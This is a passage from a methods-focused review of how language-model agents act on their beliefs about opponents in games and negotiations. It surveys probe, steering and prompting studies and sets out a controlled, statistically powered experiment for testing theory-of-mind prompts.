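The researchers also calculated the regret of an imaginary player that always makes the best response to the model's predictions. Comparing this with the model's actual regret gives the cost of not acting on its own predictions. These are the results against opponents that always make the same move:

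| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

The simple program learns the payoffs by trying each move. The language models predicted almost as well as the program but played far worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this mismatch a "knowing-doing gap", which is another name for the belief-action gap.

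The models made these predictions in answer to a separate question, so the prediction wasn't in the prompt when they chose a move, as it is with predict-then-act prompting. With Mixtral, predict-then-act prompting reduced regret from 0.881, when the prompt simply asked for a move as a question, to between 0.643 and 0.676, but ordinary chain of thought reduced it to 0.648. Predict-then-act prompting didn't clearly beat chain of thought in Battle of the Sexes or the prisoner's dilemma either, so the improvement may have come only from Mixtral writing more before it moved.

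The wording also affected how accurate the predictions were. Mixtral was right 97% of the time when it continued a record of the game, and 60% when it answered a question. A theory-of-mind prompt is closer to a question, so it may not get a model's best prediction.

### When the prediction is certain

Riemer and colleagues then gave Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move, so a wrong prediction was impossible. The table shows regret per round, again against opponents that never change their move. The predict-then-act row shows the better of two versions.

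| Prompt | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Chain of thought | 0.213 | 2.475 | 0.892 |
| Chain of thought with three worked examples | 0.121 | 0.526 | 2.773 |
| Predict-then-act | 0.256 | 1.613 | 0.550 |
| Opponent's actual next move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Actual next move and a reminder to maximize reward | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
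| Simple learning program | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

Even when its prompt included the opponent's move, the model did worse than a program that learned everything from scratch. The model only had to look up which move would score highest against the opponent's, but it often failed. Worked examples of good reasoning helped more than the opponent's move did in two of the games, but they greatly hurt the model's performance in the prisoner's dilemma.

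The prisoner's dilemma results don't really measure adaptation, since defecting is the best response to any opponent that never changes its move. Riemer and colleagues propose testing whether a game requires adaptation by taking the best strategy against one randomly chosen opponent and calculating its regret against another. With unchanging opponents, this regret is 1 per round for rock-paper-scissors and 0 for the prisoner's dilemma. The regret in the last column therefore comes from cooperating, which could be due to misreading the payoffs or to a preference for cooperation. Regret fell from 0.767 to 0.241 when the researchers removed the payoffs from the prompt that included the reminder.

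DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, did much better. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors against unchanging opponents was 0.074, slightly lower than the simple program's. Yet when asked, it correctly predicted only 64% of the opponent's moves, and it would have had a regret of 0.544 if it had acted on those predictions. An agent can evidently adapt well without being able to state an accurate forecast.

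In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model failed against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. The model predicted 89% of the opponent's moves correctly but had a regret of 4.789 per round. This fits Kang's analysis of players who respond only to the opponent's next move.

### Checking moves against stated beliefs

A similar gap appears in games with hidden information. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters play five games, including small versions of poker and Liar's Dice. After each move, they asked the model in a separate call how likely each possible hidden state was, such as each card the opponent might hold. They calculated which moves were best given the model's answer.

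The models chose one of these moves 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. Their scores were low partly because they sometimes made the same move whatever the situation. In the games where their moves mostly depended on the situation, Qwen2.5-14B beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral-Nemo by 17, while OLMo-2-13B was 4 points below chance.

These figures may exaggerate the inconsistency. The question about beliefs described an opponent that couldn't be exploited, but the request for a move didn't describe the opponent at all, so a model could have assumed a different opponent when it chose its move. To judge this, we would need to know what information the model had when it chose.

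### Reading beliefs from inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe estimates something from these numbers, such as the probability that the opponent will choose A, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers find the weights using games in which they know the right answer, without changing the language model, and then test the probe on new games.

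If such a simple formula gives accurate answers, the hidden states must contain the information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied linear probes to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their main experiments, the model played a two-option game with random payoffs against an opponent that chose option A with a fixed, hidden probability. They showed the model up to 30 rounds of history and probed its hidden states just before it named its next move. They also asked the model directly for the opponent's probabilities, given the same history.

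They did the same in a three-player poker game and in The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know a secret word and tries to hide it. Altogether, they compared the probes with the models' verbal answers on five questions:

| What the probe or the model had to identify | More accurate |
|---|---|
| How often the opponent chooses each option | Probe |
| The game's Nash equilibrium | Probe |
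| An opponent's card in poker | Probe |
| Which player is the chameleon | Probe |
| The secret word | Verbal answer |

The exception is due to a cruder method of measurement. A standard probe doesn't work for secret words, so the researchers instead measured how closely the hidden states matched the model's internal representation of each word.

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models have more accurate beliefs than they report. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the probes, which learned from thousands of games with known answers, while the models answered without practice. For example, the researchers drew each opponent's probability of choosing A evenly from 0 to 1, so if an opponent has played twice and chosen A both times, the best estimate of that probability is 75%. A probe can learn this from its training games, but a model has no information about how the researchers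 drew the probabilities and might reasonably answer that the opponent always chooses A.

A linear formula trained on the raw history and payoffs, without the hidden states, did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose A, a task that takes little more than counting. But the formula's answers for the Nash equilibrium were no better than chance, so in that case the language model must have worked out something that the raw numbers didn't directly contain.

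The decoded beliefs became less accurate when the model had to combine several inferences. In one version, the prompt described two types of opponent by how often they chose A, and the probes identified the right type more than 75% of the time for the larger models. When each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

Llama also updated its beliefs less accurately as games went on. If one type chooses A 28% of the time and the other 63%, each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. In early rounds, Llama's decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount. Later they changed too little, and by round 10 the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen below half of its initial value. An agent that bargains for many rounds might therefore stay too close to its early estimate of the counterpart.

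### Changing the belief and watching the action

Sobotka and colleagues used steering to test whether the decoded beliefs affect a model's choices. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's hidden states, which pushes the model towards a particular belief without changing the prompt. For example, they pushed it towards believing that its opponent mostly chooses B, then checked whether its choices moved closer to those it makes against an opponent that actually mostly chooses B.

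The steering worked in about 70% of trials in the two-option games, compared with 50% by chance. It did no better than chance for gpt-oss in poker. It also did no better than chance in The Chameleon, where it relied on the cruder method for secret words.

This is evidence of a weak causal link between the belief and the action, which could have two explanations. The model may represent its opponent accurately but use that information badly. Or it may base its choice on a more complicated representation that overlaps only partly with the one the probe found. Sobotka and colleagues regard the second as one way the first could happen, since accurate information is available and the model doesn't fully use it. They could still read the information from the late layers where the choice takes shape, so the model doesn't seem to lose it before then.

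They then wrote the belief that the probe had decoded into the prompt. This is close to what a theory-of-mind prompt does, except that the decoded belief is probably more accurate than one the model would write itself. Adding it changed the models' choices a great deal, so written beliefs seem to affect actions much more strongly than hidden ones. But it didn't consistently increase the models' payoffs.

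*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in gpt-oss-20b. The agent had no counterpart and only had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. When the researchers replaced its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its action followed the replacement. Editing its hidden states had much less effect on its actions.

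They also compared the agent's moves with the moves its decoded beliefs favored. Letting it reason reduced the gap from 0.467 to 0.268, although the probes' estimates of its position became less precise. Reasoning may therefore have improved the link between belief and action rather than the belief itself. But the researchers had to infer what the agent valued from its own moves, and the inferred values predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning, barely above the 25% expected by chance. After reasoning, they predicted 45%. The gap could have narrowed partly because the second set of values fit the moves better.

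### How much better could the models have played?

Sobotka and colleagues also calculated what each model would have earned by acting optimally on its decoded belief. If p is the probability that the opponent chooses A, then

value of A = p × (payoff if both choose A) + (1 − p) × (payoff if only the opponent chooses B)

and the value of B follows in the same way. Choosing the option with the higher value would have improved the expected payoff in about 95% of games for all three models. Acting on their verbal answers would also have improved their play, so the models failed to use even the beliefs that they could state.

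The 95% figure counts even very small gains, because a model that gives the better option a 99% chance still earns slightly less than a rule that always chooses it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random choice to perfect play, and acting on its decoded belief would have covered 96.2% of the rest. Replacing each model's probabilities with its single most likely choice didn't change the conclusion.

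But much of this loss had nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. In the published sample prompt, choosing A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points and choosing B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. When payoffs are drawn at random, half of all games have an option like this. If acting on the decoded belief helped in 95% of games, then in at least 45% of all games the model did worse than it should have even though it didn't need to know anything about its opponent.

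The models also favored particular letters. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but they gave B much less when B was the best response. They still favored A after the researchers listed B first. Writing the belief into the prompt reduced this bias, but an agent with this bias needs more help choosing an action than understanding its opponent.

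The basic prompt required the model to answer with only one letter. This makes the experiment good for studying what happens inside the model in a single step, but a poor guide to how agents behave when they can write out the calculation first.

### Newer models

The researchers couldn't read the hidden states of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they compared these models' choices with their verbal answers. GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't reason before answering, was much better than the open models at using its stated beliefs. Acting optimally on those beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of games with two options and 28.1% of games with three.

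Some of that rise probably occurs because fewer of the larger games have an option that is best whatever the other player does. With random payoffs, a player has such an option in half of games with two options each, but in only a ninth of games with three. If GPT-5.4 mini made no mistakes when it had such an option, its failure rate in the remaining games was about 17% with two options and 32% with three. The failure rate still rises, but by less than in the original figures.

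GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before they answered, which improved their stated beliefs in almost every test and mostly removed their preference for particular letters. Sobotka and colleagues give the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so we don't know how large the gap is for the reasoning models. In the reasoning that the researchers read, Claude already wrote down beliefs about its opponent, so a prompt asking it to do so would have added little.

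### Reasoning about the opponent in unfamiliar card games

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, studied written reasoning on a much larger scale. They built a program that generates new two-player betting games, so that models can't rely on memorized strategies. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. Another language model then scored the reasoning behind 9,778 moves for how much it dealt with the opponent, private information such as the player's own cards, and planning ahead.

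They also used simulations to measure what each game demanded. Each extra point for reasoning about private information was associated with 1.15 more chips per game in the one-third of games where that information mattered most than in the other games. For planning, the figure was 0.93 chips in the games where the best move depended most on later events. Reasoning about the opponent had no such relationship with winning, although the models wrote slightly more about their opponents in games where the opponent mattered more. Results were similar across four judging models.

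We can't tell from these correlations whether any kind of reasoning caused the higher winnings. A stronger model may both plan further ahead and estimate odds better, and it could be winning chips because of the better estimates. A player may write more about its opponent when it is in a difficult position, which would hide a real benefit of that reasoning. The written reasoning also may not be what produced the move. To test whether reasoning raises winnings, researchers would have to change the reasoning while keeping the model and the cards the same.

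Reasoning about the opponent also had little chance to help in these games. Each match was a single deal against an anonymous opponent, and the models remembered nothing from earlier deals. In the simulations, tailoring a move to a known opponent gained almost nothing on average. We therefore can't infer much from the result about negotiations in which the counterpart reveals more with every offer.

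Shadarevian and colleagues ran one experiment that changed what the models knew. They had language models write complete strategies for 20 of the games, then had other models play against these strategies. These models played the same deals with and without a full description of the opponent's strategy in the prompt. The description improved their results by an average of 0.72 chips per game (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30).

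For five of the games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each strategy. On a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores just above 1 are due to chance in the deals. The two frontier models used the description almost perfectly, while the older Llama model apparently gained nothing from it in these games. The belief-action gap may therefore be small in newer models when they have exact information about what an opponent will do. However, the description specified what the opponent would do in every situation, which is far more information than a guess that a seller wants a quick sale.

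### What a prompt can repair

A theory-of-mind prompt can get a model to write down a belief that it had enough information to form but hadn't stated. This is worth doing for a model that otherwise answers immediately, since written beliefs affect its choices more than hidden ones do. The written belief may be less accurate than the best estimate a probe could find, but in the two-option games the models' stated beliefs were accurate enough to support better play.

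To act on a belief about its counterpart, an agent also has to work out which move the belief favors. Suppose the bicycle buyer, who will pay at most $260, thinks the seller has a 40% chance of accepting $205 and an 80% chance of accepting $220. The $220 offer is better because it saves an average of 0.8 × $40 = $32 against the buyer's limit, compared with 0.4 × $55 = $22 for the lower offer. An agent prompted to list the seller's goals can do so correctly without estimating these chances or calculating the average savings. It can then make the same offer it would have made without the list, or give something away for nothing, as the informed sellers did in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations.

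A prompt that makes the agent compare the likely results of several offers addresses this step more directly. It would also depend more on predicting reactions than on naming preferences, and in Hua and colleagues' experiments it was accurate next-action predictions that were associated with better deals. But instructions may not be enough for a model that makes mistakes in the comparison, as Llama 3 did when its opponent's next move was known. Such a model may need training or a separate program to do the arithmetic.

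Models that reason well without being told to may instead lack information about their opponent. This was the case for GPT-5.4, which could exploit a strategy once it had the description. Telling it to think harder about the opponent can't supply facts that the opponent hasn't revealed, although in a negotiation it might lead the agent to ask for them.

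## How to test the instruction against controls

If a company's language-model agent negotiates with suppliers, comparing its contracts with and without a theory-of-mind prompt may be enough to decide whether to use the prompt, but it can't show why the prompt works. *CoSToM* (2026) gives an example of a negotiation in which a model responds sensibly when told to "infer and respond" and incoherently when given a generic command. The better instruction both mentions the counterpart and calls for thinking, so an experimenter needs control arms that separate the two.

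The five-issue negotiations in *Mind or Message?* would suit this experiment because a program can calculate the value of every possible deal. With 100 points in each side's table and a walk-away value of 30, we can score an agent by

utility = (points − 30)/70

so that the best possible deal is worth 1, a 65-point deal is worth 0.5, and walking away is worth 0.

### Seven versions of the prompt

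| Version | What the agent receives | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The rules and its own point table | | |
| Neutral text | The same, plus unrelated text as long as the theory-of-mind prompt | Plain | A longer prompt |
| Chain of thought | An instruction to reason before each offer, with no mention of the supplier | Neutral text | Written reasoning |
| Self-focused | Questions about its own beliefs, wants and intentions | Chain of thought | Answering set questions |
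| Theory of mind | The same questions about the supplier | Self-focused | Attention to the counterpart |
| True preferences | The theory-of-mind prompt and the supplier's point table and walk-away value | Theory of mind | Knowing the preferences instead of guessing |
| Wrong preferences | The theory-of-mind prompt and a table from another negotiation | True preferences | The accuracy of the table |

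An instruction to think step by step is only a few words long, so the experimenter should add neutral text until it is as long as the other prompts.

Leaving the supplier out of the chain-of-thought instruction won't stop a strong model from thinking about the supplier. An agent forbidden to do so would hardly be a normal negotiator, so it would be better to count how often the reasoning in each version mentions what the supplier wants. If chain of thought leads to such remarks nearly as often as the theory-of-mind prompt does, similar scores would suggest that this model doesn't need to be told to think about its counterpart, not that doing so is useless.

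The self-focused prompt may also make an agent play worse, as a similar instruction may have done to Galinsky and colleagues' control buyers. We should therefore attribute a gain to attention to the counterpart only if the theory-of-mind prompt beats both the self-focused prompt and chain of thought.

The supplier's table should leave out tactical advice, which Cosentino and colleagues included with their lists. It should also give exact points, since some models in Erdogan and colleagues' experiments made more use of these than of rankings.

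The experimenter can create the wrong tables by shuffling the suppliers' tables so that no negotiation keeps its own. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of prompts that help small models repair computer code, counts such a shuffle as a placebo. The shuffle preserves the prompt's structure but breaks the link between its content and the task. If agents do equally well with true and shuffled tables, they either ignore the content or benefit just from having something to write about. If shuffled tables make them do worse than the theory-of-mind prompt alone, they are at least acting on what they read. A careful agent might notice that the supplier's offers don't fit the table and stop relying on it, so the experimenter should also check what the agent believes by the end.

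### Choosing neutral text

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) shows how a missing placebo can mislead researchers. Adding worked examples to a prompt sometimes makes a model less accurate, and one explanation is that the examples distort its hidden states. The paper compares the shift in hidden states caused by examples with the shift caused by random text. On one task, models with a larger shift from the content of the examples tended to benefit more from them (correlation 0.65, p = 0.043), the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The paper recommends that any study of this kind include a random-text or other length-matched control, because researchers cannot otherwise separate the effects of length and content.

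Irrelevant text can also affect how models play games. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small models play repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In some games, the players exchanged a one-sentence message before each round. The researchers then replayed recorded decisions with different text in place of the partner's latest message and calculated how often the model would be expected to switch moves between rounds. These are the reductions in switching compared with no message, in percentage points:

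| Text before the move | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual message | 12.9 | 4.4 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Unrelated text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 |

For Falcon, unrelated text had about the same effect as the actual message. For Qwen, it had more than half the effect, but the same text increased switching when it appeared to come from the partner. The estimated effect of the message's content on Qwen is therefore about 6 points compared with the first placebo and 21 compared with the one that appeared to come from the partner. The larger estimate may be partly due to the placebo itself, because it is strange for a partner to send an irrelevant message.

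In the contract experiment, the neutral text should be something a company might put in an agent's instructions, such as a description of how it files old contracts. It should appear in the same position and format as the theory-of-mind prompt. Several texts on different subjects would be better than one, in case a particular text affects the results.

### Keeping the amount of reasoning equal

Prompts of equal length can still lead to different amounts of reasoning. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) studied persuasion between agents and found a persuasion rate of 65.8% with a model's own reasoning, 62.3% when the researchers replaced it with padding of the same length, and 70.9% when they filled the space with one repeated conclusion. Negotiators normally keep their reasoning private, so the result may not carry over to them, but it shows that reasoning can have an effect that depends little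 on its quality.

Models that reason by default should have the same reasoning effort setting in every arm of the experiment. Kang's base arm had reasoning switched off, which made the comparison hard to interpret. Ideally, the experimenter would run every arm at both low and high effort to see whether built-in reasoning makes the prompt redundant.

The same setting doesn't guarantee the same amount of text, since questions about the supplier may lead the model to write more. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) includes the number of generated tokens in its statistical analysis to test whether extra computation explains the differences between conditions. This check is useful, but adjusting for tokens may hide a real benefit if an agent needs 200 more tokens to work out what the supplier wants and makes a better offer as a result. Giving every version the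 same fixed token limit avoids the adjustment, although an agent with several questions to answer might run out of space.

### Rewording the prompts

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews evidence that formatting, example order and irrelevant details can change a model's answers. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested hundreds of thousands of prompt variations on 120 tasks and found that certain kinds of rewording could substantially improve many models' results. A theory-of-mind prompt polished for weeks might therefore beat a hastily written control for reasons unrelated to the counterpart.

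The effect of wording can be large compared with the differences that researchers want to study. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) measured how well language models simulate the participants in behavioral studies. It compared four designs for the simulated participants and three wordings of one of those designs:

| Model and study | Range across wordings | Range across designs |
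|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, Study 2 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| Mistral Nemo, Study 8 | 6.0 points | 13.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Study 2 | 1.3 points | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Study 8 | 13.3 points | 24.4 points |

In the first row, rewording a single design changed the score by three-quarters as much as switching between designs.

Rewording a prompt can change the direction of an effect. In *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), models predicted outcomes for 224 imaginary people under two housing conditions, then did so again with a paraphrased prompt. The predicted effect of housing on overdoses kept its direction for every person with DeepSeek v3.2, but for only 49% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32% with GPT-OSS-120B. Not all of the other cases were reversals, because a change between some effect and no effect also counted as a mismatch.

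Other behavior is more stable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models' choices when 262 prompts were reworded. Its procedure is worth copying, because an unchecked paraphrase might drop a constraint and change the task. One model rewrote 285 prompts, and two others independently checked that each new version kept the same meaning and constraints, used natural English and differed enough from the original. The researchers discarded a version if either judge objected on any point.

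For the contract experiment, ten checked wordings of each instruction seem reasonable, each used in a tenth of the scenarios. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) changes only the prompt's opening instruction, which makes it easier to trace a difference to the wording. Yadav and colleagues also tried different prompt templates and found no significant effect on their results.

The experimenter should also vary the order of the issues and the labels of their settings, because models can prefer an option just for its label, as Sobotka and colleagues found with the letter A. The story around the game can also matter. In two of Lorè and colleagues' four games, messages made Gemma 2 9B switch moves less often with a business story but more often with a social one.

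### Choosing the other side

In the main experiment, only one agent should receive the theory-of-mind prompt. If both had it, the buyer's score could rise because the buyer reasoned better or because the supplier became more generous. The experimenter can then try giving the prompt to the other agent instead, or to both. Prompting both is worth testing because Mu and colleagues found that two agents that modelled each other at the same depth did far worse than a pair in which only one modelled the other.

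The simplest counterpart is a script that, for example, gives up a few points each round until it reaches its walk-away value. It follows the same rule whichever prompt the agent has, and the experimenter can calculate the best possible play against it. A language model can respond to a well-aimed argument, unlike a script that reads only the numbers, but it adds noise and its own bargaining tendencies to the results.

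I would test the instruction against several scripted opponents first, then against language models from different developers. If a prompt helps only against one predictable script, the agent may have learned little about handling other counterparts. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) took a similar approach, training a small model on games against six scripted opponents, in both roles, and also testing it against a more sophisticated script and GPT-5.4.

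The tested agent should play buyer and supplier equally often, and each side should open half of the negotiations. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, buyers did better than sellers even without any information about the other side. A prompt might therefore help only one role, and a test of buyers alone would miss this.

### Measuring the result

The company's main concern is its own utility, and the average has to include negotiations that fail. Cosentino and colleagues' trade template shows how much this can matter. When both Qwen agents had lists of each other's priorities, the template raised the seller's average utility from 0.440 to 0.463. These averages cover only agreed deals, though, and the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. The paper doesn't combine the two results, but we can do it ourselves by counting every failure as zero, the value of walking away:

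without the template: 0.87 × 0.440 = 0.383

with the template: 0.80 × 0.463 = 0.370

The apparent gain of 0.023 has become a loss of about 0.01. Both differences are within the noise, with standard errors of roughly 0.023 and 0.031. The equivalent sellers in the paper's other experiment averaged 0.419 without the template, which differs from 0.440 by nearly as much as the template's apparent gain.

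Leaving failed negotiations out of the average can make a prompt appear to help even when no agent bargains better. If the prompt makes an agent walk away from deals that would have given it 0.2, the average of the remaining deals rises, but the agent gets nothing instead of 0.2. The experimenter should therefore include failures in the main average and report the deal rate separately.

Joint value helps show whether the agent found better trades or took more from the supplier. Distance to the Pareto frontier shows how much both sides could still improve. If a deal gives each side 0.50 and the nearest deal on the frontier gives them 0.56 and 0.58, the distance is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. Comparing the results with random acceptable deals, as Li and colleagues did, keeps the experimenter from crediting the agent with value that almost any agreement would have created.

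Measuring the accuracy of the agent's inferences is harder because only some versions ask for them. The experimenter can copy the conversation at fixed points, such as after the third round, ask the same questions about the supplier in every copy, and score the answers against the supplier's actual table. The original negotiation continues without the questions or answers, so the measurement doesn't give every agent a theory-of-mind prompt.

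To test whether an agent acts on its beliefs about the supplier, the experimenter can assume those beliefs are true and calculate which packages the supplier would accept. The experimenter can then compare the agent's next offer with the package that is best for the agent among these. Offers near the end of the talks are more informative, because an agent may deliberately open by asking for more than it expects to get.

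A more direct test is to restart a negotiation from the same point with different notes in the agent's context. One copy has notes that the supplier cares most about quick payment, and another has notes that it cares most about a long contract. If the agent makes the same offers in both, its written beliefs aren't affecting its moves. This resembles Sobotka and colleagues' steering experiment, but it changes the written belief instead of the hidden one.

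Having another language model judge whether the moves fit the reasoning would be easier but less reliable. Yadav and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of three human readers and found an average correlation of 0.28. The correlation was 0.03 on whether a responder's reasoning fitted its assigned character. GPT-4o often approved incoherent reasoning because the final decision looked right.

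### Why repeated negotiations are not independent

Ten offers in one negotiation aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because a weak opening affects everything that follows. Ten negotiations over the same scenario aren't independent either, because if the two sides' priorities happen to fit together well, all ten will probably produce good deals.

*Beyond Successful Play* handles this correctly in its training data. It presents each of its 9,600 recorded decisions in two formats but doesn't count them as 19,200 independent observations. It also assigns all decisions from the same match to either the training set or the test set.

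The intraclass correlation measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for no more similar than any others to 1 for identical. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a value of 0.27 for responses to the same prompt. Suppose we ran ten negotiations for each of ten scenarios, and results within a scenario were this similar. Their average would then be about as uncertain as that of 29 independent negotiations:

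100 / (1 + 9 × 0.27) ≈ 29

Treating the 100 results as independent makes the average look more precise than it is. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026), standard errors that allowed for grouping were 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as those that ignored it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that this ratio can reach three or more.

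The correction can change which results look convincing without changing the estimated effects. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), large effects survived it, but several small ones didn't. Most of the reasoning effects in Yadav and colleagues' ultimatum games didn't survive it either.

One way to make the correction is to resample whole scenarios:

1. Draw as many scenarios as the experiment contained, allowing repeats.
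2. Keep every negotiation from each scenario drawn, for all versions of the prompt.
3. Calculate the difference between the versions.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* used 15 tasks with five attempts at each, and its intervals account for the dependence between attempts at the same task. Treating the attempts as independent would typically have made the intervals about a third too narrow.

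### Pairing and mixed-effects models

Using the same scenarios for every version of the prompt removes much of the noise. An easy scenario tends to raise all the scores, so its effect mostly disappears when we subtract one version's score from another's. If each version's scores have a standard deviation of σ and the two sets have a correlation of r, the variance of the difference is

2σ²(1 − r)

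With unrelated scenarios it would be 2σ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of negotiations needed.

A mixed-effects model extends this idea to all seven versions. It describes each result as

utility = overall average + effect of the prompt + effect of the scenario + effect of that prompt in that scenario + remaining noise

The statistical model estimates one average effect for each prompt and treats the scenarios as a sample from a larger set of possible negotiations. It also includes a term for each prompt's effect in each scenario, because a theory-of-mind prompt may help when the parties have something to trade and do nothing otherwise. If the experimenter repeats each scenario and leaves out this term, the average effect will look too certain. The model should also have a term for the wording, because otherwise a result that depends on a few phrases that happen to work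 may look general.

Mandujano Reyes shows how easy it is to choose the wrong terms. In a comparison of six language models on 1,497 exam questions, the first analysis allowed for differences between the 14 subjects but not between individual questions. Allowing for differences between questions reduced the standard error for comparing two models from 0.0157 to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a simple paired comparison. In the contract experiment, the equivalent mistake would be to allow for differences between employment offers and supplier contracts but not between individual scenarios.

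### How many negotiations to run

Cosentino and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the number of deals that such an experiment needs. When neither Qwen agent had a list, the seller's average had a standard error of 0.018 over 87 deals, so the standard deviation was about 0.018 × √87 = 0.17. Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04, roughly the size of the informed Qwen seller's loss, at the usual 5% significance level. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but the standard formula gives

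2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.17² / 0.04² ≈ 280 agreed deals per arm

if the scenarios aren't paired. Cosentino and colleagues had between 78 and 88 deals per arm in that experiment, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.07. Their failure to find smaller effects is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

Including failures as zeros raises the standard deviation of the scores to about 0.22, which increases the required sample size to roughly 470 negotiations per arm. Pairing would reduce this to about 240 scenarios if the paired scores had a correlation of 0.5.

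Comparing seven versions in pairs gives 21 comparisons, a few of which could easily look significant by chance. In a simulation of six comparisons between four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false positive 19% of the time. In the real exam results, 5 of 15 differences looked significant, but only 3 remained so after correction for multiple comparisons.

The experimenter should therefore choose a few comparisons before seeing the results. I would choose theory of mind against chain of thought, theory of mind against the self-focused prompt, and true against wrong preferences. Holm's method compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Planning for the strictest threshold raises the requirement to about 320 scenarios, or 32 for each of the ten wordings. With seven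 versions and two roles, that makes 4,480 negotiations per model.

The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and the five-issue game may have a different standard deviation from the car negotiations, so a small pilot should be used to estimate both. If the full experiment is too expensive, I would drop some versions of the prompt before cutting the number of scenarios. A well-powered comparison of theory of mind with chain of thought would be more useful than seven averages that are too imprecise to distinguish.

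Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, would make the scores less variable, but Mandujano Reyes advises against it. The results should describe the agent at the temperature people will use.

Running more negotiations with one model can't show that the prompt works for other models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive and not generalizing beyond the models tested.

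### Controls in the main studies

None of the main studies had all of these controls. In the table below, "other reasoning" means that the researchers compared the prompt or information with a version in which the model reasoned in writing without being told to consider the counterpart. "True information" can be the counterpart's preferences, intentions or next move.

| Study | Neutral text of equal length | Other reasoning | Self-focused prompt | True information | Another game's information |
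|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Riemer and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sohail and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kang | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yadav and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hua and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
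| Hwang and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cosentino and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes, with advice | No |
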